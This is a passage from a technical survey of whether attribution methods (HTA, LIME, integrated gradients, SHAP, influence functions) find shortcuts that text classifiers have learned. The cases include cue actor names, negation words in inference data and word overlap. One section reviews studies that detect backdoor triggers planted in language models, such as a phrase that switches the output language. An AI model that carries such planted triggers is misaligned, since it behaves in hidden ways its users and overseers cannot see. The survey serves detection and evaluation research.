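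### Head-based Token Attribution

The same researchers turned this finding into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). The score of token i is a sum over selected heads:

HTA(i) = Σ Aₗₕ(i) · LD( xₗ₋₁(i) · Wₗₕ ), for all (l, h) in H

- **H** is the set of selected heads, where (l, h) means head h in layer l. A head qualifies if its output at the last token of the prompt favors either label by more than a threshold.
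- **Aₗₕ(i)** is the attention weight that the head gives to token i when it computes that output.
- **xₗ₋₁(i)** is the vector for token i that the previous layer passes on.
- **Wₗₕ** is a matrix that converts this vector into what the head would contribute if it gave token i all of its attention.
- **LD** converts that contribution into a logit difference. For a vector z, LD(z) = z · (u_A − u_B), where u_A and u_B are the vectors that GPT-2 uses to compute the logits of "A" and "B".

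These made-up numbers for a single head show why the formula needs both factors:

| Token | Attention weight | Logit difference at full attention | HTA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sandler" | 0.60 | 5 | 3.0 |
| "terrible" | 0.05 | 8 | 0.4 |
| An opening quotation mark | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Attention weights alone would rank the quotation mark second, although it has no effect on the answer. "Terrible" contains the strongest evidence for a negative label, but this head passes little of it on.

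*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also argues for treating attention heads differently. It notes that earlier methods based on attention weights were accurate for some language models and highly inaccurate for others.

HTA needs one run of the classifier and no gradients. LIME needed 1,000 or 3,000 runs for each review (the paper gives both figures).

### Telling a cue name from a random name

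To compare HTA with LIME and integrated gradients, Eshuijs and colleagues took 1,000 positive reviews and made two versions of each, one with the Bad actor and one with a random name. Each method scored the name in both versions, using either the sum or the maximum of the absolute scores of the name's tokens. A good method should give the Bad actor higher scores than the random names.

They used two measures of separation. AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the toxicity study, is here the probability that a randomly chosen cue name scores above a randomly chosen other name. Cohen's d is the distance between the two mean scores, divided by their pooled standard deviation:

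d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √( (σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2 )

AUROC can't exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes between methods that all separate the names well. If the scores follow normal distributions, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A d of 3 then gives an AUROC of 0.983, and a d of 6 gives more than 0.9999. Doubling the distance d barely changes the AUROC but leaves much more room for error in choosing a threshold.

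HTA and LIME had similar AUROCs, both higher than that of integrated gradients. HTA had a larger Cohen's d than LIME, so a threshold estimated from a few examples should be more reliable with HTA.

This task is easier than the one Bastings and colleagues set, where a planted token had to outrank every other token in the text. Suppose the Bad actor always scores 0.4, random names score 0.1 and "terrible" scores 0.9. The AUROC for the names is 1, but the cue never ranks first. The developer would also have to know to compare names. The results therefore can't show whether HTA would beat the L2 norm of the gradient, which was the best method on BERT and which the researchers didn't include here.

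The separation between names also weakens as the cue gets rarer. At the lowest frequencies, the most important head's attention and its effect on the logits were similar for the Bad actor and random names. This may not be a failure of attribution, because the classifiers mostly didn't rely on the names at those frequencies, which left little for a method to find.

HTA also ranks words differently from the other methods on reviews with no planted names. In one review that ended "Rating: 4/10", the top word was "10" for HTA, "vampire" for LIME and "annoy" for integrated gradients. HTA scored "10" higher than "4", presumably because the rating is only clear once both numbers have appeared. In another review, which blamed the director for a "terrible flick", the top word was "director" for HTA and "terrible" for LIME.

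A token's vector in GPT-2 can also contain information from the words before it, so "director" may have scored highly because it followed "terrible". Someone looking for shortcuts might mistake it for one. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that if a classifier does read the whole sentence, the label information may end up at the final period, which HTA would then highlight. They also caution that they tested only actor names and only a decoder model, in which each token has access only to earlier ones.

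### Disabling the heads

HTA identifies particular heads, so the researchers disabled them to test whether the shortcut would disappear. This reduced the ACAC from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original actors by less than 1 point.

With the heads disabled, the Bad actor lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points, but the Good actor still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3 points. Eshuijs and colleagues note that later heads can compensate for disabled ones, and that harder cases may require more targeted edits to the model.

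A component that responds to a cue doesn't always control the behavior the cue triggers. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (*LLM Forensics*, 2026) studied language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed three-word phrase. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into many features, with only a few active at once. In the larger model, one feature in an attention layer detected the French trigger phrase perfectly, but removing it didn't stop the switch. Removing features from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, cut the share of French continuations from 82 to 3 percent.

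High attribution scores didn't reliably identify the features that mattered either. In the last layer, a gradient method marked the best detectors as drivers of the French output. But when Antoun and colleagues removed the selected features from that layer, the share of French rose from 71 to 77 percent.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar gap in GPT-2. They trained small sentiment classifiers on its internal features and scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. With a nonlinear classifier, the three methods' rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only at 0.20 to 0.28 with the measured size of each feature's effect on GPT-2's output. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

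They also edited sentences to create known differences. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance.

### Instruction-tuned models

Many people now classify text by prompting an instruction-tuned model instead of fine-tuning one on labeled examples. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared the two approaches using versions of Gemma-2b, a language model from Google.

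They masked the 10 percent of tokens with the highest scores and had a second model fill the gaps with text meant to reverse the label. If the prediction didn't change, they masked another 10 percent, up to a limit of 50. A method does well if few tokens need to change. The averages for 200 sentences from SST-2, with one of their three editing models, were:

| Method | Fine-tuned Gemma, tokens masked | Instruction-tuned Gemma, tokens masked |
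|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 33.4% | 41.5% |
| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| Gradient times input | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| Random order | 44.6% | 44.8% |

The L2 norm beat a random order by 11 points on the fine-tuned model, but only by about 3 on the instruction-tuned one. On a news-topic dataset, no method consistently beat a random order on the instruction-tuned model. Integrated gradients did badly throughout, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps, which may be too few.

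They used an editing model because the instruction-tuned Gemma is sensitive to unnatural text. When they replaced high-scoring tokens with the unknown-word token, about 97 percent of the resulting texts were less probable under that model than nearly all the originals. For the fine-tuned version, the figure was about 1 percent. This sensitivity could also distort LIME and Kernel SHAP scores.

The experiment had no planted cue, so it can't show how often a method finds a shortcut. A token that helps reverse a prediction may be a shortcut or good evidence.

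Another problem is that if a model writes an explanation before its label, the explanation becomes part of the input for the label and can receive high scores. In Nguyen's experiment with integrated gradients, the generated words received 29 percent of the total attribution, compared with 25 percent for the question. When he held the generated words fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. ActorCorr avoids this problem because the label is the first token GPT-2 produces.

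### Planted cues in larger models

In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a text cue in a classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The classifier received an image of a digit and a short text record. In 2 percent of the inputs, a line beginning "Site:" revealed the label. The researchers kept only test inputs where the classifier followed this line despite contrary evidence, so they knew what an attribution method should highlight.

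They measured the overlap between the highlighted text and the planted line, divided by the total text covered by either one. A perfect match scores 1:

| Method | Overlap with the planted line |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.24 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.62 |
| EAGLE | 1.00 |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | 1.00 |

EAGLE searches for parts of the input that are sufficient or necessary for the output. Counterfactual Modality Attribution, the researchers' own method, searches for edits to the image and text that change the prediction. It edits these records one whole line at a time, which makes it easier to match a planted line exactly. The test was also small, with 15 inputs per kind of cue before filtering.

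Other recent work offers less evidence. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) shows integrated gradients highlighting a planted word in one text, but one example isn't enough to estimate a hit rate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for a planted word without any input text by comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of a clean one. The basic score ranked a piece of the trigger first in 11 of 12 runs on one model with 362 million parameters, but in none of three runs on a model with 1.5 billion. A corrected score did better on small models, but the researchers didn't test it on the larger one.

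Studies of more capable models haven't used planted cues. Hasić and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial model, on 47 dermatology cases. The text's share of the attribution rose from 30 to 53 percent as the case descriptions got longer. This increase is plausible, but nobody knows the correct shares. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined language models' mistakes on realistic benchmarks. It found that masking about two high-scoring tokens was usually enough to move the model away from its error, which shows that those tokens mattered, though they may not have been shortcuts.

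As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of how often token attribution finds a known planted cue in a classifier built on one of the largest current models. Gradients and HTA require access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use them on models that companies offer only as a service. They could still test deletion or LIME if the service returns label probabilities. If they can't fine-tune the model, they could plant the cue in labeled examples in the prompt, then check that the model relies on it before scoring any words.

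## Do the scores find negation words and other known artifacts in natural language inference?

Negation words are an obvious test for token attribution on real data, because word counts had already linked them to contradiction. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses four of them ("nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing") with a standard MultiNLI training split of 206,175 pairs. According to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), 14,671 of the hypotheses contain a negation word. Of those pairs, 76 percent are contradictions, 14 percent neutral and 10 percent entailments.

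Two studies used integrated gradients to look for artifact words in trained classifiers. Both found negation words, but neither measured how often the method finds them when a classifier relies on them.

### Do the highest scores fall on words that predict a label?

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, compared attribution scores with word counts. They first ranked the words in the training data for each label by local mutual information (LMI):

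LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log [ p(y|w) / p(y) ]

LMI is PMI multiplied by how often the word and the label occur together, so it favors common words. "Nobody" appears in about 550 SNLI contradictions and has a PMI of 1.48, and the product is about 815. A word with 10,000 occurrences, 40 percent of them in contradictions, has a PMI of only 0.26, but its product is about 1,050. The second word would rank higher, although it barely helps predict the label.

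Du and colleagues kept the top 5 percent of words. The resulting list contains "not", "no" and "never", but also many function words, punctuation marks and numbers. They then trained BERT classifiers on MultiNLI and on FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, and computed integrated gradients for every training example. The table shows how often the highest-scoring words were on the list:

| Dataset | Top word | At least one of the top two | At least one of the top three |
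|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 25.3% | 51.3% | 66.0% |
| FEVER | 10.8% | 26.9% | 31.4% |

They conclude that the classifiers rely heavily on the listed words. But these figures mean little unless we know how often a random word would be on the list. Suppose that 30 percent of the words in a typical MultiNLI pair are on it, which is plausible for a list full of function words. Then one random pick would be on the list 30 percent of the time, at least one of two picks 51 percent, and at least one of three 66 percent. In that case, the MultiNLI results would be no better than chance. The results also combine all the listed words, so there is no separate rate for negation.

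A second result is harder to explain by chance. In MultiNLI, the highest-scoring word was in the hypothesis for 76 percent of entailed pairs, 95 percent of contradictions and 96 percent of neutral pairs, even though the hypothesis is usually the shorter sentence. In FEVER, it was in the claim for 84 to almost 100 percent of examples, depending on the label.

However, these scores don't show that the classifier ignored the premise. Du and colleagues added an LSTM on top of BERT and applied integrated gradients only to this last part of the network. Its inputs are BERT's output vectors, which mix information from both sentences. The vector at "not" may have a high score because of information BERT added from the premise. Du and colleagues also reduced each word's scores to an L2 norm, so a high score could be evidence for or against the label.

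Some indirect evidence suggests that the attribution scores contain useful information. Du and colleagues gave each training example a shortcut score, based partly on whether either of its top two words was on the list and partly on how similar its attributions were after the first epoch and at the end of training. They then retrained BERT to be less confident on examples with high shortcut scores. Its accuracy on the hard part of MultiNLI, where a hypothesis-only classifier fails, rose from 75.4 to 77.1 percent. When they shuffled the shortcut scores among the examples, accuracy fell to 73.7 percent instead. The attribution scores therefore helped to pick out the right examples, though this doesn't show that they identified the right words.

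### Masking words until the prediction flips

Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, used attribution to propose possible shortcuts, then tested them on a second dataset. They examined a RoBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI in three steps:

1. **Extract a pattern.** Integrated gradients ranks the tokens of a pair. A procedure called input reduction masks them one at a time, starting with the lowest score, until the predicted label changes. The tokens that remained just before the change, together with the label, form a pattern. In their example from sentiment analysis, the words "don't" and "like" are left with the label negative.
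2. **Measure its generality.** In new data, they find all the inputs that contain the pattern's words. Generality is the percentage of these inputs that the classifier gives the pattern's label.
3. **Check whether it works only on familiar data.** The pattern has to go with correct predictions on the original dataset and worse performance on the new one.

They ran the first step on 1,000 random examples and used ANLI, the dataset whose annotators tried to fool strong models, as the new data. To measure the loss in performance, they compared two F1 scores:

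F1 difference = F1 on new inputs that contain the pattern's words − F1 on all new inputs

A pattern counted as a shortcut if its generality was above 50 percent, more than 70 percent of the matching predictions on MultiNLI were correct, and the F1 difference was below −5 points. They discarded patterns that matched fewer than 100 ANLI examples. The paper lists four shortcuts for inference, each of which also includes the marker between the two sentences:

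| Words | Predicted label | Generality | Correct on MultiNLI | F1 difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | Contradiction | 80.3% | 99.3% | −9.0 |
| "not" | Contradiction | 55.0% | 94.5% | −55.6 |
| "soon" | Neutral | 64.1% | 100.0% | −6.5 |
| "is", "always" | Neutral | 60.8% | 96.6% | −5.2 |

The F1 score on all of ANLI was 77.8. For pairs with "never", it was still about 69, so the classifier was probably right about many of those it called contradictions. For pairs with "not", it was only about 22.

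The rule that "not" means contradiction probably can't explain all of that loss. The classifier predicted a label other than contradiction for 45 percent of the pairs with "not". If F1 is close to accuracy here, more than half of those predictions were wrong too. Pairs with "not" may be harder in ANLI, where annotators could use negation to confuse a model.

Haraguchi and colleagues describe "soon" and "is always" as previously unknown shortcuts. "Soon" makes sense as a cue for neutral, because a worker can make a hypothesis uncertain by adding a time that the premise doesn't mention. But the evidence for both patterns is weak. The paper doesn't give the number of ANLI examples for each pattern, but with 100 examples, an F1 score near 78 would have a standard error of roughly 4 points. The differences of −6.5 and −5.2 are just beyond the threshold, so they could be due to chance, especially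 if the researchers tested many patterns. The paper also reports generality without a comparison group. The 64 percent for "soon" would be less impressive if the classifier labeled half of all ANLI pairs neutral.

The published table is a selection of patterns with strong results, so readers can't use it to calculate recall, the share of a classifier's shortcuts that the method finds. The paper doesn't report how many patterns passed the thresholds or check which known artifacts the method missed. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm that a discovered pattern reflects the classifier's reasoning.

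Input reduction is also a risky way to explain a single prediction. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) introduced the procedure in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* and found that SNLI hypotheses shrank to an average of 1.5 words before the prediction changed. In one contradiction example, the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" was reduced to "dancing". The premise described a man and a woman dancing in the street, so the remaining word would suggest entailment, if any label. The classifier still predicted contradiction with 0.71 confidence.

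On entailed pairs, people who saw the shortened hypotheses were 28 percent accurate, compared with 76 percent for those who saw the full ones. They also found the shortened hypotheses about as sensible as ones shortened at random. A classifier may be overconfident on such fragments, so the surviving word isn't necessarily the reason for the original prediction. The second step of Haraguchi and colleagues' method helps because it tests each pattern on complete sentences.

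Their results for sentiment raise a different doubt, because the shortcuts they found include "worst", "Excellent", "Perfect" and "poor", which a good classifier should use. The classifier had learned from tweets, and many of the neutral Amazon reviews in the new data mix praise and complaints. "Worst" alone isn't enough to label a mixed review, and F1 fell by 25 points on reviews that contained it. Under this method, a word is therefore a shortcut if the classifier gives it too much weight in new data, even if the word is relevant.

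### What does a high score on "not" mean?

The premise "The shop was closed on Monday" entails the hypothesis "The shop was not open on Monday". A competent reader needs the word "not" to see this, because without it the hypothesis would contradict the premise.

Two simple rules show why a high score on "not" is ambiguous. Let M be the logit for entailment minus the logit for contradiction. Let n be 1 if the hypothesis contains "not" and 0 otherwise. Let a be 1 if the rest of the hypothesis agrees with the premise and −1 if it conflicts with it. Then

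- a careful classifier uses M = 4a(1 − 2n)
- a classifier with the shortcut uses M = 4(1 − 2n), which ignores the premise.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Right label | M, careful | M, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop was closed | The shop was not open | Entailment | 4 | −4 |
| The shop was closed | The shop was open | Contradiction | −4 | 4 |
| The shop was open | The shop was not open | Contradiction | −4 | −4 |
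| The shop was open | The shop was open | Entailment | 4 | 4 |

Deleting "not" changes M by 8 under both rules, whatever the premise, so a method that reports only the size of the effect would give "not" the same high score for both classifiers. In the first row, the shortcut is visible because the shortcut classifier wrongly predicts contradiction. But a real classifier with the same shortcut might get this pair right if the words that the two sentences share push its prediction back toward entailment, and "not" could still have a high unsigned score.

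A signed score for entailment would help with the first pair, since "not" counts for entailment under the careful rule and against it under the shortcut. Deleting "not" would also help, because it lowers M for one classifier and raises it for the other. But when the shop was open, the two classifiers behave identically with or without "not". This case is more common in MultiNLI, where most hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions.

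Premise edits like those of Srikanth and Rudinger would distinguish the careful classifier from the one with the shortcut. If we changed "open" to "closed" in the premise, the careful classifier would switch from contradiction to entailment, while the other would still predict contradiction.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain why the context has to change. They call a word like "not" necessary but not sufficient, because the label depends on the word but the word alone can't determine the label. They also point out that changing the context introduces new words, which may cause other errors. For example, a classifier might fail on the new premise because it hasn't learned that "closed" is the opposite of "open". Testing both premises with "The shop was open" would help rule that out.

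Deletion is more informative when the negation doesn't affect the right label. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) calls a negation important if removing it changes the label, and unimportant otherwise. *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (2018) reports a test with unimportant negations. For example, "The manager heard the doctor did not resign" doesn't entail "The manager heard the doctor", with or without "not". Most of the pairs that the models got right had a negation word only in the premise. When the researchers removed the negation words, accuracy fell to nearly zero, so the models' correct answers had depended on those words.

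### What attribution adds to word counts

Two classifiers trained on the same dataset can learn different shortcuts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) edited inference pairs and found that BERT relied on some negation patterns that RoBERTa ignored. Attribution scores, unlike word counts, can also differ between such classifiers, so scores from a developer's own classifier can suggest which of the many words statistically linked to a label she should test first.

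Scores can also suggest an explanation for a particular mistake. In an example from Du and colleagues, the premise mentions raising national saving to 19 and the hypothesis gives national savings as 18. The classifier wrongly predicted entailment, and Du and colleagues blame the number 18, which the scores highlighted. Word counts could not connect that number to this prediction. Still, "18" might also score highly for a classifier that compared the two numbers correctly, so the explanation needs a test, such as changing the number.

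Input reduction can find combinations such as "is" and "always" without anyone listing all possible word pairs. But Haraguchi and colleagues didn't compare their patterns with a ranking by PMI or z-score, so it isn't clear that finding "soon" required attribution. A developer could instead have looked for words that are unusually common in neutral hypotheses, then measured how the classifier treats them in new data.

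### The missing hit rate

Without scoring any words, several studies tested whether inference models rely on negation. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set. The added phrase is always true, so the correct label stays the same. The accuracy of six models fell from 64–74 percent to 40–52 percent.

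Most of that drop occurs even without negation. Adding "and true is true" instead lowered accuracy to between 47 and 58 percent. For each model, the version with "not" was only 3 to 10 points worse than this control.

Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, came closer to testing whether gradients can discover a cue. They used a gradient-based search to find single words that cause errors when placed before the hypothesis. For entailed pairs, the words it found included "nobody" and "no". They ran the search on an older network, then tried the words on ELECTRA-small:

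| Word before the hypothesis | Accuracy on entailed pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 90.2% |
| Random word | 71.2% |
| Word from the search | 25.8% |

So gradients from many examples can be used to find well-known artifact words without a starting list, and the effect carries over to another model. But the search finds words to add, while token attribution scores the words already in a text, so the result doesn't show where "nobody" would rank in an ordinary hypothesis. Sentences such as "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside" are also ungrammatical, which makes the right label unclear.

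Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, measured how removing negation in the hypothesis affected a RoBERTa classifier's contradiction predictions. It lowered the probability of contradiction relative to entailment by 0.195, but relative to neutral by only 0.051. Negation therefore mattered mainly for choosing between contradiction and entailment, where it often should matter. A score for the contradiction logit alone would not show this difference.

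No published study appears to have measured how often an attribution method ranks a negation word near the top in inference pairs where an independent test shows that the classifier relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested reliance but didn't score words. Haraguchi and colleagues did, but without an independent test. Du and colleagues planted a rare quotation mark in some entailed MultiNLI pairs, after which a classifier labeled every test pair with the mark as entailment. This setup could have tested whether attribution finds a known shortcut, but they used it to evaluate their training method and didn't report where integrated gradients ranked the mark. More recently, Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracked the share of gradient times input that fell on planted tokens during training, but didn't study negation.

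Such a study could use the validation part of the MultiNLI split, which has 613 entailed pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis. Researchers could edit the premises to separate the pairs where a classifier predicts from the negation word alone from those where it interprets the sentence correctly. They could then compare the word's rank in the two groups. If it ranked equally high in both, the scores would identify negation words but wouldn't distinguish a shortcut from correct reasoning.

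Other attribution methods would also be worth testing, since both main studies used integrated gradients. In tests with planted tokens on BERT, integrated gradients did much worse than the L2 norm of the gradient. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients also performs poorly on large language models, where it gives too much weight to tokens early in the text.

Large language models can make the opposite mistake with negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right answer to the wrong one in only 45 to 58 percent of the negated prompts, but in 92 to 97 percent of the versions without negation. Adding the negation still shifted the logits toward the right answer in at least 95 percent of cases, but attention in the later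 layers pushed the models back toward the wrong one. "Not" could therefore have a high attribution score even when a model answers as if the word weren't there.

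## Does tracing a prediction to training examples find what highlighted words miss?

Token attribution scores the words of the input, so it can't show where the classifier learned to use them. It also can't score a pattern such as word overlap. Instance attribution instead scores each training example by its influence on one prediction. A developer can then read the most influential examples and look for something they have in common.

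### Influence functions

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to delete it, retrain the classifier and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for each of 10,000 examples means training 10,000 more classifiers. Influence functions, a statistical tool that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the change without retraining. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) applied them to BERT classifiers.

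Let L(z) be the classifier's loss on an example z, which is high when the classifier fits z badly. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast this loss changes with each of the classifier's parameters. The influence of training example zᵢ on the prediction for a test input zₜ is

influence(i, t) = ∇L(zₜ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(zᵢ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If zᵢ had slightly more weight in training, the parameters would move in the direction −H⁻¹ · ∇L(zᵢ). Multiplying this movement by ∇L(zₜ) gives the change in the test loss, and reversing the sign makes the score positive for examples that support the prediction. Han and colleagues compute the test loss for the label the classifier predicted, even if it is wrong, because they want to explain that prediction.

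The theory assumes that the loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and that training ran until the loss stopped falling. BERT meets neither condition, so Han and colleagues tested the influence scores by retraining. For each test input, they removed the tenth of the training examples with the most positive influence and retrained the classifier. Its confidence fell by an average of 6.0 percent for sentiment and 11.6 percent for inference. Removing a random tenth lowered confidence by 1.7 percent for sentiment and hardly changed it for inference. The scores can therefore be used to find groups of examples that affect a prediction, but this test doesn't show that they rank single examples correctly.

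Computing the scores is slow. Han and colleagues fine-tuned only the last four layers of BERT on 10,000 examples and approximated H⁻¹, but one test input still took about ten minutes.

### Cheaper scores

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, compared influence functions with several simpler scores:

| Method | Score of training example i |
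|---|---|
| Influence function | ∇L(zₜ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(zᵢ) |
| Relative influence | cosine of H^(−1/2) · ∇L(zₜ) and H^(−1/2) · ∇L(zᵢ) |
| Gradient dot product | ∇L(zₜ) · ∇L(zᵢ) |
| Gradient cosine | cosine of ∇L(zₜ) and ∇L(zᵢ) |
| Euclidean similarity | −‖hₜ − hᵢ‖² |

Here h is the vector the classifier computes for a text just before its output layer. The cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors, not on their lengths.

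Gradient length matters because examples that the classifier fits badly, such as mislabeled ones, have long gradients. Suppose the test input has the gradient (1, 0), an ordinary training example has (0.2, 0) and a mislabeled one has (2, 4). The mislabeled example ranks first by dot product (2 versus 0.2), but the ordinary one ranks first by cosine (1 versus 0.45). Influence functions share the dot product's weakness, and the same high-loss examples tend to come up for many different test inputs.

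In an extreme case, the list of influential training examples is nearly the same for every input. Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, fine-tuned three small language models on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs and collected the ten most influential training pairs for each test pair. For BLOOM, a model with 560 million parameters, influence functions returned only 30 different training pairs across the whole test set. To save time, Yu and colleagues used only the gradients of the classification layer, which may have made the lists more alike.

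In the 2021 comparison, an influence function over five layers of BERT took about five minutes per test input. Using only the last layer took less than 0.01 seconds and gave a similar ranking. Euclidean similarity took less than 0.0001 seconds, but its rankings were only modestly correlated with the gradient-based ones, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues warn that a similar example isn't necessarily an influential one. Still, when they removed each method's top 500 training examples and retrained, similarity did as well as influence functions on sentiment. The probability of the original prediction fell by 0.54 with similarity and 0.53 with influence functions. On MultiNLI, it fell by 0.27 with similarity and 0.41 with influence functions.

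### Do influential examples agree with highlighted words?

Han and colleagues compared influence functions with gradient times input on 50 film-review sentences and 30 inference pairs. The pairs came from HANS, the test set McCoy and colleagues built to expose the word-overlap shortcut. In HANS, every word of a hypothesis also appears in its premise, but only half the pairs are entailments.

In one test, they deleted a word from the input and computed the influence scores again. The table shows how many of the top 0.1 percent of training examples stayed on the list:

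| Deleted word | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive score | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Middle score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Most negative score | 75.6% | 33.0% |

If word highlighting and influence functions agree, deleting the word that most supports a prediction should change the list of influential training examples the most. It did for sentiment analysis but not for natural language inference. A second test, which checked whether influential training examples contained the highlighted words, had the same result. Han and colleagues conclude that highlighting words may be enough for sentiment, while influence functions may suit inference better.

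The inference results may have another explanation. Deleting a word with an extreme score, positive or negative, changed the list far more than deleting one with a middling score. We would expect this if the size of the score was informative but its sign was unreliable, and gradient times input often seems to have given planted tokens the wrong sign on BERT. The experiment is therefore evidence against one attribution method on inference, not against highlighting in general.

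### Word overlap in the influential examples

One HANS example pairs the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" with the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". BERT correctly predicted entailment. The training pairs that most supported this prediction were about other subjects, but in each pair the premise and hypothesis shared words. In one, both were "Because you're having fun". Another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". These examples suggest that the classifier may have relied on word overlap.

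To measure this, Han and colleagues fitted a curve to each test input's influence scores:

overlapᵢ = a · sᵢ² + b · sᵢ + c

Here sᵢ is the influence of training pair i, in standard deviations from the mean, and overlapᵢ is its word-overlap rate. When a is positive, overlap is higher among the pairs with the most influence in either direction. For HANS inputs, a averaged about 0.0033. If we ignore the middle term, a pair five standard deviations from the mean would have an overlap rate about 0.08 higher than a pair with average influence. For ordinary MultiNLI inputs, a was 0.00065.

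Han and colleagues also negated the hypotheses of the entailed HANS pairs, so that "the lawyers saw the professor" became "the lawyers did not see the professor". The coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, and the one for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. They interpret this as two artifacts competing for the prediction.

But the measure doesn't distinguish predictions that followed the shortcut from those that didn't. The coefficient for overlap was 0.00328 when BERT predicted entailment for a HANS pair and 0.00330 when it didn't. Perhaps an input with high overlap brings up training pairs with high overlap whether or not overlap decides the answer. Han and colleagues themselves say that an artifact a classifier exploits should appear in the influential examples, but that finding it there doesn't prove the classifier exploited it.

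The 2021 comparison was narrower because it used only HANS pairs that BERT had wrongly labeled as entailment. The average overlap rate of the most influential training pair was 0.43 for influence functions, barely above the 0.40 for random pairs. It was 0.55 for relative influence and the gradient cosine, and 0.56 for Euclidean similarity. These figures come from last-layer gradients, so they don't directly contradict Han and colleagues. Still, even the best methods retrieved training pairs with only moderately more overlap than random ones, and someone reading ten pairs could easily miss the difference.

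Yu and colleagues got better results on HANS by ranking training pairs according to whether the same neurons were important for them as for the test input. This retrieved more high-overlap pairs than the influence-based methods did.

### Highlighting words in the training examples

A list of influential examples leaves the developer to work out what they share. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour and colleagues proposed training-feature attribution (TFA), which also highlights words in those examples. It has four steps:

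1. **Choose the inputs to explain.** These could be ordinary validation examples or a small set of difficult ones.
2. **Rank the training examples.** For each input, score every training example with an instance attribution method, such as relative influence or Euclidean similarity.
3. **Score the words in the influential examples.** Apply token attribution to the influence score instead of a logit. With gradients, this means computing ∇I(zₜ, xᵢ, yᵢ) with respect to the embeddings of training text xᵢ, where I is the influence score and yᵢ is the label.
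4. **Present the results.** For an abstract artifact, show the training examples with their words highlighted. For a lexical artifact, take the top word from each of the most and least influential examples and list these words by frequency.

You can also look for lexical artifacts without word scores by training a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to separate the most influential training examples from the least influential ones using only the words they contain. The words with the largest weights go on the list of possible artifacts.

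For a linear model, the idea works exactly. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, show this with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the features while keeping the weights small. Its prediction for a test input x is

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ Σₖ xᵢₖ · (A · x)ₖ, where A = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

X holds the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and λ controls how strongly the model shrinks its weights. Each term is the contribution of one feature in one training example. Suppose there are two features, and the second is nonzero in only one training example, which has features (0, 2) and label 2. With λ = 1, the prediction for the test input (0, 1) is 2 · 2 · 1/(4 + 1) = 0.8, all of which comes from the second feature of that example. A neural network has no such exact sum, and the gradient only estimates how the influence would change.

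Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider the choice of inputs the biggest weakness of their approach. If the inputs don't trigger the shortcut, the method may not find the training examples behind it.

### Finding ratings in film reviews

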